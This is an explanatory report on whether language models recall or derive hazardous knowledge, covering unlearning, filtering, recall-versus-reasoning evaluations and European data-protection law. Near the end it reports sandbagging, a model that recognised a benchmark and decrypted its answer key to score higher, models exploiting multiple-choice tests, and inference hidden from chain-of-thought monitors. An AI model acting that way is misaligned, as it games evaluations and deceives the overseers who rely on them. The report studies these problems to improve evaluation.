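To test four existing unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They used the methods to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Removing a relationship so that it could not be deduced from the others could require more than ten deletions.

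Gradient ascent could erase the target with little damage, but no method removed at least 80% of a minimal set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. The closest was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of the set. The 80% removal threshold is lenient, because if even one fact from a minimal set survives, the target can still be deduced unless the method happens to have deleted another fact needed for that deduction.

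### Finding and cutting the supporting facts

A developer can't delete supporting facts without knowing which ones the model has. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, built a system called DUMIC that looks for them. Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the *Harry Potter* novels, are siblings. DUMIC works in three stages:

1. Search. The system asks the model for facts about Ron, then about the people and things in its answers, until a chain of facts reaches Ginny. It also decodes names from the model's internal activity that don't appear in the answers.
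2. Select. Another language model checks whether the facts in each chain really imply the target. The system discards chains that fail this check or that contain facts the model doesn't confidently know.
3. Sever. The system picks the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain. The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it.

As an invented example, suppose the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% confident that Molly is Ron's mother. It is 60% confident that Arthur is Ginny's father and 70% confident that Molly is Ginny's mother. Deleting the two facts about Ginny breaks both chains and removes a total confidence of 1.3. Deleting the two about Ron would remove 1.7, so DUMIC would delete the facts about Ginny.

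The researchers tested DUMIC on the 100 facts from the novels with the most supporting chains. The table shows results for a version of NPO that also trains on text the model should keep. The forgetting score measures how far the model's confidence in the supporting chains fell, from 0 for no change to 1 if every chain broke. The last column gives the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answered as it had before.

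| Model | Facts deleted | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.58 | 84% |

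DUMIC preserved less of Qwen's nearby knowledge with the other four unlearning methods, leaving about 75% to 78% of answers unchanged. Deleting everything was sometimes much worse, reducing Gemma's scores for both nearby facts and general reasoning to zero with two of the methods.

A model with a high forgetting score may still be able to work out the target, because the score is an average over chains and the model needs only one intact chain. DUMIC also missed many chains. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid ones, while a map of relationships that the researchers built from the novels contained 2,794.

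The method also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. A developer trying to remove a hazardous subject would probably have far more than 200 targets, and the links between them would be harder to map than a family tree.

### Facts scattered over many documents

A model can also infer something from thousands of hints, none of which matters much alone. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about a mystery place called "City 50337" in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). Each statement gave only the city's distance or direction from a known city. One distance puts the place on a circle around the known city. A second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which one is correct.

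The researchers used five mystery places, with about 5,000 statements for each. They added noise to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres, because these would have given the answer away. GPT-3.5 could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the statements in the prompt. It didn't always succeed, but it consistently beat the baseline.

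GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 statements in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. They think this makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned model was recalling the distances and combining them when it answered. More likely, it had worked out the city during training and later recalled the result, although no document had stated it.

In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's formula from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. But both were unreliable, and smaller models in particular struggled with complex patterns.

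Treutlein and colleagues worry that a developer could delete every statement of a hazardous fact and still leave hints to it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Inferring the missing fact was easier in their experiment than it would usually be in pretraining. The model was trained on thousands of statements about one place under a new name, and it only had to match that name to Paris, a city it had already learned about. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as well as guessing on questions about hazardous biology, so any hints left in their training data were apparently not enough to work out the answers.

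Later research has found models combining other kinds of training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier in training to make inferences about examples of behaviour they see later. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that other training data show to be reliable. A filter that checks each document separately can't detect such combinations.

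### Harmful answers from permitted questions

Sometimes the user does the combining, as with the two harmless database questions that together reveal whether someone has the sickle cell trait.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of this problem, in which an attacker can piece together the information they want from answers that are each acceptable. Most safety tests instead measure whether an attacker can make a model produce a forbidden output, which a provider can check for one answer at a time.

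They measure the harm by how much the answers raise the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If that confidence is p beforehand and p′ afterwards, the leak is:

p′ × log(p′ / p)

A rise from 10% to 90% gives a leak of 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea.

A provider could try to cap the expected leak. If the answers are independent, the leaks at most add up, so a total cap of 1 across 100 questions allows 0.01 per question. The provider could meet the cap by randomly returning either the model's real answer or a blank. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, it can return real answers only 2% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions then get 2% of the usual benefit.

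Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with this kind of guarantee makes the model less useful to some honest users. The proof concerns the worst case, so a provider that accepts some risk can withhold less. The defence would also require a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what attackers already know, and nobody can list questions about hazards that nobody has discovered. Still, the theory shows why refusing to state C isn't enough. The provider also has to withhold A or B, which other people may need.

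### Twenty algorithms

A model can deduce a family relationship in a step or two, but a technical method may take many steps, some far from obvious. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recover 20 famous algorithms (procedures for computing something), including Dijkstra's for finding the shortest route through a network and Euclid's for finding the largest number that divides two others.

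Training a new model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so the researchers used unlearning. They started with three open-weight models: two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. Gemma and one version of Qwen were "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. For each algorithm, the researchers trained a copy of each model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about that algorithm.

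They then set programming problems whose time limits required a method about as efficient as the missing algorithm. The model could run its code, and after a failed attempt it received comments from another copy of itself. Some prompts added a general hint, and others explained the algorithm step by step in plain language. The researchers ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each level of help. The table gives the average share of trials that succeeded.

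| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (thinking) | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (standard) | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B (thinking) | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Before unlearning, the two thinking models could solve almost all of the problems. Afterwards, there were nine algorithms, out of 20, that no model recovered even once without a hint.

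The algorithms that models recovered tended to rest on a simple idea. Kadane's algorithm finds the run of consecutive numbers with the highest total in a list. It adds up the numbers one by one and starts again whenever the running total drops below zero. The thinking models found it in at least 96% of trials. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2 × 2 grids of numbers using seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight. It does this using sums that look arbitrary until they cancel out. No model found it without a step-by-step explanation.

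The results with step-by-step explanations show that a model can often program an algorithm that it couldn't come up with. They don't measure invention, because the prompt already contained the method.

Feedback helped the thinking version of Qwen succeed more often but didn't help it recover any additional algorithms. Without comments on its failures, it wrote less and less, often gave up, and succeeded in 20.5% of trials. Comments from a copy of itself raised this to 30.1%, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. In all three conditions, it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms.

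### How much was memory?

In another test, Zhao and colleagues skipped the unlearning and prevented four thinking models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, from writing the name of the target algorithm. This cut their success rates by 19% to 39%. The researchers conclude that writing a name such as "Dijkstra" acts as a cue that lets a model recall the rest, and that without it the model has to find another way to the solution.

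Blocking the name made the models succeed less often but rarely prevented success entirely. On average, they solved 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% before. The block may also have disrupted their writing in ways unrelated to memory. They still did well on general reasoning tests, but those tests would rarely have required the blocked names.

After unlearning in the main experiment, between 4% and 10% of the models' answers to test questions, on average, still revealed something about the algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, 18% to 28% did. Any leftover knowledge would make an algorithm easier to recover, so Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what these models could invent.

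But unlearning also damaged the models, which would make recovery harder. Gemma originally scored 82.2% on problems from a mathematics competition. It scored 53.3% after it unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost, and 45.6% after it unlearned a method for reversing a transformation used in text compression. Both algorithms are among the nine that no model recovered. Some failures may therefore be due to this damage rather than the difficulty of reinventing the algorithm, so the recovery rates aren't a dependable upper limit on what even these models could recover.

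### Why small models set no ceiling

Much larger models can derive far more. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. He discovered the proof while working with Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

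Claude can't have recalled the proof, because nobody had published one. But Claude still had the knowledge the proof relied on. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. As with the cryptographic weaknesses, a developer trying to prevent the discovery by filtering would have had to remove much of the mathematics behind it.

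The proof also took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, which a novice attacker couldn't provide. Easier problems may need less guidance. Torres describes 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. A leading model may therefore have little trouble finding an algorithm that a 12-billion-parameter model never finds.

### Does it help to make a model derive the answer?

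A defender of removal can accept all this and still argue that it is better to make a model derive hazardous information step by step than to let it recite it, because derivation takes more work and gives the provider a chance to notice.

Removing knowledge from a model should hinder an attacker most when the model needs a long derivation to recover it and the result is hard to check. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the whole derivation has about a 36% chance. Someone who can easily test the result can keep trying, and ten independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success. In software and mathematics, a computer can often do the testing. In biology, a test may take weeks of laboratory work, and a novice may not be able to tell whether a failure came from the derivation or their own technique. Removal should therefore delay an attacker more in biology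 than in cybersecurity.

Monitoring seems promising because a provider can read a model's chain of thought, whereas a recalled answer may appear without warning. Maccoby and Wang's classifier relies on this visible reasoning and interrupts it at the first leak. But the model that identified City 50337 never wrote out its reasoning, and Treutlein and colleagues regard such silent inference as an obstacle to monitoring. As with deanonymization, attackers can also evade monitoring by splitting up their requests or running an open-weight model privately.

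Silent inference is probably a smaller problem for difficult derivations. Without hints, the thinking version of Qwen recovered algorithms more than four times as often as the standard version, although the two also differ in their training. GPT-3.5 struggled to combine even 200 distances given in its prompt when it couldn't reason in writing. If models need to write out their hardest reasoning, a monitor can read it in the cases where removal has left the model the most to work out. The monitor still has to recognize a dangerous conclusion, which is harder if nobody has described the hazard before.

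So removal is most useful when the missing knowledge takes many steps to rebuild, the result is expensive to test, and the provider controls access to the model. Removing a fact like Wyatt's parentage does very little, because a model can deduce it in one step from two facts that nobody thought to delete.

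## Tests that separate recall from reasoning

Before choosing a safeguard such as data filtering, a developer needs to know whether a model recalls its answers or derives them. To find out, an evaluator changes one thing, such as the wording of a question or the text the model trained on, and checks whether the model's score changes. Any one of these tests can mislead, so evaluators need to use several.

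### Changing the question

The easiest test is to reword a question without changing its meaning. A model that memorized the question should do worse on the new version, while one that can work out the answer should do about as well.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions that has been online for years. They also tested the models on two new versions of each question, written by GPT-4o. One version used different words, and the other described key things instead of naming them, so "Paris" might become "the city with the Eiffel Tower". Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

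These drops are weak evidence of memorization. With about 100 questions, chance alone can easily shift one model's score by five points. GPT-4o did better on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them. The indirect versions also require the extra step of working out what the description refers to. And a model trained on many wordings of a fact can recall it however the evaluator phrases the question, so a steady score doesn't prove that the model is reasoning.

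A more revealing test changes the question so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a problem that told a model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The model followed the usual order anyway. Under the new rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. An answer of 14 points to recall and 20 points to inference, while 17 would show only that the model had made a mistake. Evaluators should therefore count how many wrong answers would have been right before the change.

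*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) applied this idea to 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, often confidently giving the original solution. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to elementary school problems often cut the scores of the best models, including DeepSeek-R1, by more than 60%. A model might have taken the change for a typo and answered the original question, so the researchers also tried a prompt that said the problem contained no mistakes and asked for an answer to the question exactly as written.

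An altered question can also be harder. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote school mathematics problems with longer numbers, decimals or binary notation. OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Most people would also make more mistakes in binary, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorization. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the question unchanged and blocking the algorithm's name.

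### Questions newer than the training data

A model can't recall something that happened after its training data ends. If it does well on older questions and badly on equally hard new ones, it was probably recalling the older answers. If it does equally well on both, it was probably reasoning.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Without web access, every model scored below 2%. On BrowseComp, an older test of web research, models without web access answered up to 44.5% of questions correctly in at least one of four tries. People needed about as much effort to answer the new questions as the old ones, so the new questions don't seem harder.

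This is good evidence that the models already knew many of the older answers. It doesn't measure how well they reason, because reasoning can't supply the result of last week's football match. To test reasoning, evaluators need new problems that a model could solve with old knowledge, such as the unpublished laboratory decisions that Reilly and colleagues used. Even then, a new problem may closely resemble an old one. These tests also become less useful over time, since the next model may train on the answers.

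### Searching the training data

Evaluators with access to the training data can search it for the answer. If the answer is there, the model may have recalled it. If the search finds nothing, the model is more likely to have reasoned its way to the answer, but only if the search could have found paraphrases.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for matches to questions from programming tests, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. They used software to find passages with similar meanings, then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one match for 75.9% of the problems in the CodeForces test and for every problem in the MBPP test.

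Developers usually try to keep test questions out of training data by removing text with matching wording. None of the standard methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of these matches. So if a developer says it found no test questions in its data, that is weak evidence that a model was reasoning.

Finding an answer in the training data doesn't prove that the model used it either, because models don't memorize most of what they are trained on. A search for complete answers would also miss scattered hints, like the distances that let GPT-3.5 identify Paris.

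When a model's training data is secret, evaluators can still check whether the model has memorized the test. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced its exact wording 14.2% of the time. Knowing the subject wouldn't usually reveal which wrong answer an examiner had chosen or how they had phrased it, so many of these matches probably came from memory. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, is less convincing because it also counts cases where a model filled in a missing word from the question, which language models can often do with text they have never seen.

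### Comparing a model with a twin

Evaluators come closest to a controlled experiment by comparing the model with a twin, a second model trained in the same way but without the material in question. If the twin can't answer, the first model's ability depended on that material. If the twin does equally well, it must have derived the answers or learned them from something else in the data.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of three models on 10,000 examples. For the first copy, they replaced 500 of the examples with reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. On the other half of the test, the first copy scored 10 to 11 points higher than the second for all three models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the second copy got worse during training.

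The twins had not seen the questions in the second half, so the higher scores can't come from recalled answers. They probably come from familiarity with this type of question. Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguish training data that contains the test questions from training data that contains many examples of the same task. Either can raise a score without improving a model's general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a second test from the same field. If only the first score rises, the improvement is probably narrow.

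A model trained on filtered data may also do worse than its unfiltered counterpart for reasons unrelated to the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filter for hazardous biology had removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered model less familiar with the format. They trained both models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Each improved by only about two points on the hazardous-biology questions, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap between them.

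### Test-taking shortcuts

A model can also get the right answer by exploiting the way the test was written. On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The cybersecurity part has similar flaws. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a question that asks what a setting called "max_len" is for, where the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

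O'Brien and colleagues looked for such questions by showing three models the options without the question. The models scored 50% to 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers removed the 405, leaving a "robust" version with 868 questions. The table compares the unfiltered model with the twin with the strongest filter.

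| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 points |
| 405 guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 points |
| 868 in the robust version | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 points |

Filtering biology out of the training data made the most difference on the guessable questions. If models had answered those only by comparing option lengths, the filtering should have had little effect, so knowledge of biology evidently helps them guess from the options.

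*BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer it properly. So the robust version probably leaves out some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that a model can answer by a trick.

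The robust version still shows all the options together, so a model can compare them. The fill-in version prevents this by measuring the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. It uses only 1,076 of the questions because the others don't make sense without the options, for example when one answer is "Both A and C". The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in version, so their extra ten points or so on the robust version probably came from comparing options. But the fill-in version can favour an answer because its wording is common, not because it is right.

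Better reasoning can make shortcuts more of a problem. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning than when they had to write their own answers. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably help. Raman and colleagues recommend letting a model reason about the question before showing it the options.

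A model that eliminates wrong options on a multiple-choice test is reasoning in a sense, but about the exam rather than about biology. An attacker with a real problem has no list of four answers to choose from.

### Varying the reasoning effort

Many models let the user turn written reasoning on or off, or set its length. More reasoning should help a model derive an answer but make little difference if it only needs to recall one. Lermen and colleagues relied on this argument in their deanonymization study.

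Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also improves plain recall. All three models they tested did better on factual questions with reasoning switched on, even though most of the questions required no intermediate steps. In another test, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Even this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

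The extra text apparently gives the model more computation to find a stored fact. Real reasoning helped more than the extra text alone, largely because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the right one. So a score that rises with reasoning effort doesn't prove that the model inferred its answers.

A model can also answer correctly without written reasoning even if it hasn't memorized the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut models' written reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. With no written reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter model still solved about 20% of easy mathematics problems in English and several other languages. On competition problems, models rarely found the answer early. Some early answers may have come from memory, but Liu and colleagues think many came from computation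 inside the model. The effort test is therefore most useful for hard problems, which models seldom solve without written reasoning.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

Evaluators can also look for the training documents that influenced an answer. Ideally, they would remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, as in Feldman's definition of memorization. Influence functions estimate that change from the model's gradients, without retraining. If the most influential documents state the answer, the model probably recalled it. If the influence is spread over many documents that explain related facts or methods, reasoning is more likely.

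This test can give misleading results when many documents state the same fact. If 50 pages state the boiling point of a solvent, removing any one of them barely changes the answer, so the answer may seem not to depend on any document. Evaluators would have to estimate the effect of removing all 50 together.

Li and colleagues trace memorization in a simpler way. For each word or piece of a word in a model's reasoning, they take the model's 20 most likely choices and check whether its ranking of them matches how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data. In one example, OLMo 2 miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that one kind was "appearing 5 times". Its ranking of possible next words closely matched how often each one followed "appearing" in the training data (rank correlation 0.81), so it had probably written a common phrase instead of counting. But this is only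 a correlation, and common phrases are often correct. The method also can't identify which document an answer came from.

### Agents that search the web

A model that can search the web may retrieve the answer, or even find the test itself, instead of recalling or inferring the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined research agents on six sets of medical questions. For 60 of 100 questions from one set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page that contained both the question and its answer. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

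An attacker can also look up published information, so a realistic test of uplift should allow some retrieval. But an attacker with a new problem won't find an answer key. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in a closed environment, logging every search and page, and using private questions.

Removing useful pages from an agent's search results shows how much it depends on them. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a test in which six models could search documents from which the researchers had removed all evidence for the right answers. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. The researchers conclude that agents often use searches to confirm what they already believe. However, a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because some of the remaining documents were chosen to be misleading and may have led the models to reject answers they knew.

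Logs also need careful reading, because a model can use a shortcut it doesn't need. Anthropic found 11 BrowseComp problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved eight of them.

### Models that hide what they know

All these tests assume that a model tries to answer correctly. A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, can look like one that lacks the knowledge. It might do this to avoid restrictions, or because someone trained it to fool evaluators.

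*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise that tests whether evaluators can detect sandbagging. One team trains five models, some of which underperform in certain conditions. Some also have harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might raise false suspicions. A second team has to work out which models are sandbagging and on which tasks.

A model that deliberately underperforms is less likely to be caught if it can tell when it is being tested. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. It did this to score higher, but a model that recognized a test of dangerous knowledge could deliberately score lower.

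Deeb and Roger's retraining test is to fine-tune a model on some facts about a subject. If its score on unrelated ones also rises, the model probably knew more than it had shown. New, private questions also help because the model is less likely to recognize them.

### What an outside evaluator can do

| Test | Access it requires | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or altering questions | Permission to send prompts | Yes |
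| Using new questions | Prompts and the date the training data ends | Yes, if the developer gives the date |
| Closed-book and open-book questions | Prompts, with web search switched off | Yes |
| Varying reasoning effort | A setting that controls reasoning | Often |
| Fill-in questions | The probabilities the model gives to words | Mainly for open-weight models |
| Searching the training data | The training data | Only for a few models, such as Olmo |
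| Comparing with a filtered twin | The training data and enough computing power to train a model | Rarely |
| Tracing influential documents | The weights and the training data | Only for a few models |

The most informative tests are the hardest for outsiders to run. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, even though their models were small. Fine-tuned twins are much cheaper, and each of Spiesberger and colleagues' runs took five to eight hours on one chip. But fine-tuned twins show what a model gains from added material, not what it would lose if a developer had filtered its pretraining data. To learn that about a leading commercial model, outsiders would usually have to ask the developer to train a filtered twin and share the results.

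### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model's knowledge of one dangerous toxin. The evaluators write 200 questions that require short written answers, so the model can't guess from a list of options. They then alter each question so that the original answer is wrong. For the open-book tests, they add a page containing the relevant facts. The developer also trains a twin without any documents about the toxin. Neither model can search the web. These scores are invented:

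| Test | Original model | Filtered twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, closed-book | 72% | 20% |
| Altered questions, closed-book | 38% | 18% |
| Original questions, open-book | 88% | 85% |
| Altered questions, open-book | 84% | 81% |

The results suggest that the original model relies on recall. It scores 34 points lower on the altered questions without the page but only four points lower with it, so the altered questions aren't much harder for a model that has the facts. Most of the new wrong answers would also have been right for the original questions.

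The twin's score of 20% on the original questions supports this. About 52 of the original model's 72 points depended on the documents that the developer removed. The twin may have got its 20 points from documents the filter missed, or by reasoning from general chemistry. Its scores on the original and altered questions differ by only two points, which could easily be chance with 200 questions.

This pattern supports data filtering. Unlearning would be cheaper for a model that already exists, but it might leave the facts in the weights. Filtering also has limits, because the open-book scores show that the twin, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, can use the facts once someone supplies them. A company that runs the model itself should therefore also control what its search tool can return on this subject. If it releases the weights, it can't stop users from pasting in the missing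 facts.

If the original model had instead scored 70% on the altered closed-book questions and the twin 65%, the developer would have learned that filtering these documents achieves little, because the model would be deriving most of its answers from knowledge the filter left in place. Monitoring requests and restricting who can use the model would then be better protections.

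## What laws and company policies require

Technical tests can show which safeguard would work, but the law may also require a particular one. In Europe, a model that has memorized someone's address may itself contain personal data, and that person may then have rights over the model as well as its output. Rules on weapons depend much less on whether a model memorized an answer or reasoned its way to it.

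### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. Whether it covers a finished model, and not just the training text, therefore depends on whether anyone could extract personal data from the weights. Ireland's regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case.

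A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from it or obtain that data through prompts, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available.

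The likelihood of extracting personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about 10 million people, and an attacker can extract the phone numbers of 20 of them. The average risk is only one in 500,000, but the model fails the standard because of those 20 people. If the developer deletes their records and retrains the model, it has to test again, because deleting the most exposed records can expose others.

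The EDPB gives no numerical limit. A phone number that an attacker can extract in 20 attempts clearly fails the test, while one that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract presumably passes. Regulators have to judge the cases in between. They may require less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

Output filters aren't enough either. The EDPB points out that they may make it harder to get data through prompts without affecting someone who has direct access to the model. Regulators should also look at how the developer chose and cleaned its data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and how the model held up against known attacks, since resisting one attack isn't evidence that it would resist others.

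Developers can also document the ratio of training data to parameters. This is weak evidence, since even a model that could store only a tiny fraction of its training text has room for one person's address.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view. In a July 2024 discussion paper, it argued that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Five months later, the EDPB rejected that as a general rule. The EDPB's opinion guides regulators, but courts could still disagree.

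### People who were never in the training data

The anonymity test protects only people whose data the developer used in training. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to make inferences about other people, and a model could do that without having memorized any personal data. For example, a model that passes the test could still infer from posts an employer pastes into the prompt that a job applicant is probably pregnant.

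The GDPR still applies to the employer, who needs a legal basis for using the posts and the conclusion because both are personal data. But these duties come from this use of the model, so the applicant has no claim regarding the model's weights.

The difference also matters if a developer broke the law in training. If the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the violation shouldn't affect whether later use of the model is lawful. If the model still contains personal data, for example because it memorized some, a company that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully, even if the company had no part in training the model.

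### Erasure and accuracy

The GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in certain circumstances, have their personal data erased. If a model has memorized a plumber's phone number, deleting the web page from the training set doesn't remove the number from the weights. The right to erasure should in principle extend to the weights if they contain personal data. But retraining a large model to remove one phone number would be extremely expensive, and unlearning methods often hide information without removing it.

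The EDPB suggests measures beyond what the law requires. A developer could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. It could honour erasure requests even when the legal grounds aren't met. It could also let people report memorized data, along with the prompts that reveal it, and then assess whether unlearning would help. The opinion doesn't settle whether an output filter would satisfy an erasure request.

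These measures don't help when a model makes up a false claim about someone instead of repeating one it memorized. In March 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as convicted of murdering his children. ChatGPT invented the crime, but its answer included true details such as his home town. No document contained the accusation, so OpenAI had nothing to delete from the training data.

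A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. The EDPB's opinion explicitly includes inaccurate data that a model produces by statistical inference. In 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded that developers must respect the principle of accuracy even though their models generate probable text, because users are likely to take the answers as fact. The Norwegian man therefore has a right to accuracy, but developers can't easily guarantee it for every prompt.

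### Inferred facts and sensitive data

European law has long treated conclusions about people as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. The definition of personal data covers opinions and assessments as well as facts that someone supplied.

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied this protection to data from which such facts can be inferred. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner would count as processing sensitive data, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines was health data, even though the customer might have been buying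 them for somebody else. By that reasoning, a shop's prediction that a customer is pregnant would also be health data, even if the prediction was only probably right.

The EDPB left sensitive data outside its opinion but cited a 2023 ruling against Meta. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. This makes training on web pages legally awkward, because a web archive with billions of pages will certainly contain some sensitive data.

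In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception meant for sensitive data that remains in a system by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data from being disclosed or used to produce outputs. Because the exception is meant for accidental data, it wouldn't help a company that asks a model to work out people's religion. Parliament and the member states must agree on the change before it becomes law, and they may alter the wording.

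### A right to reasonable inferences

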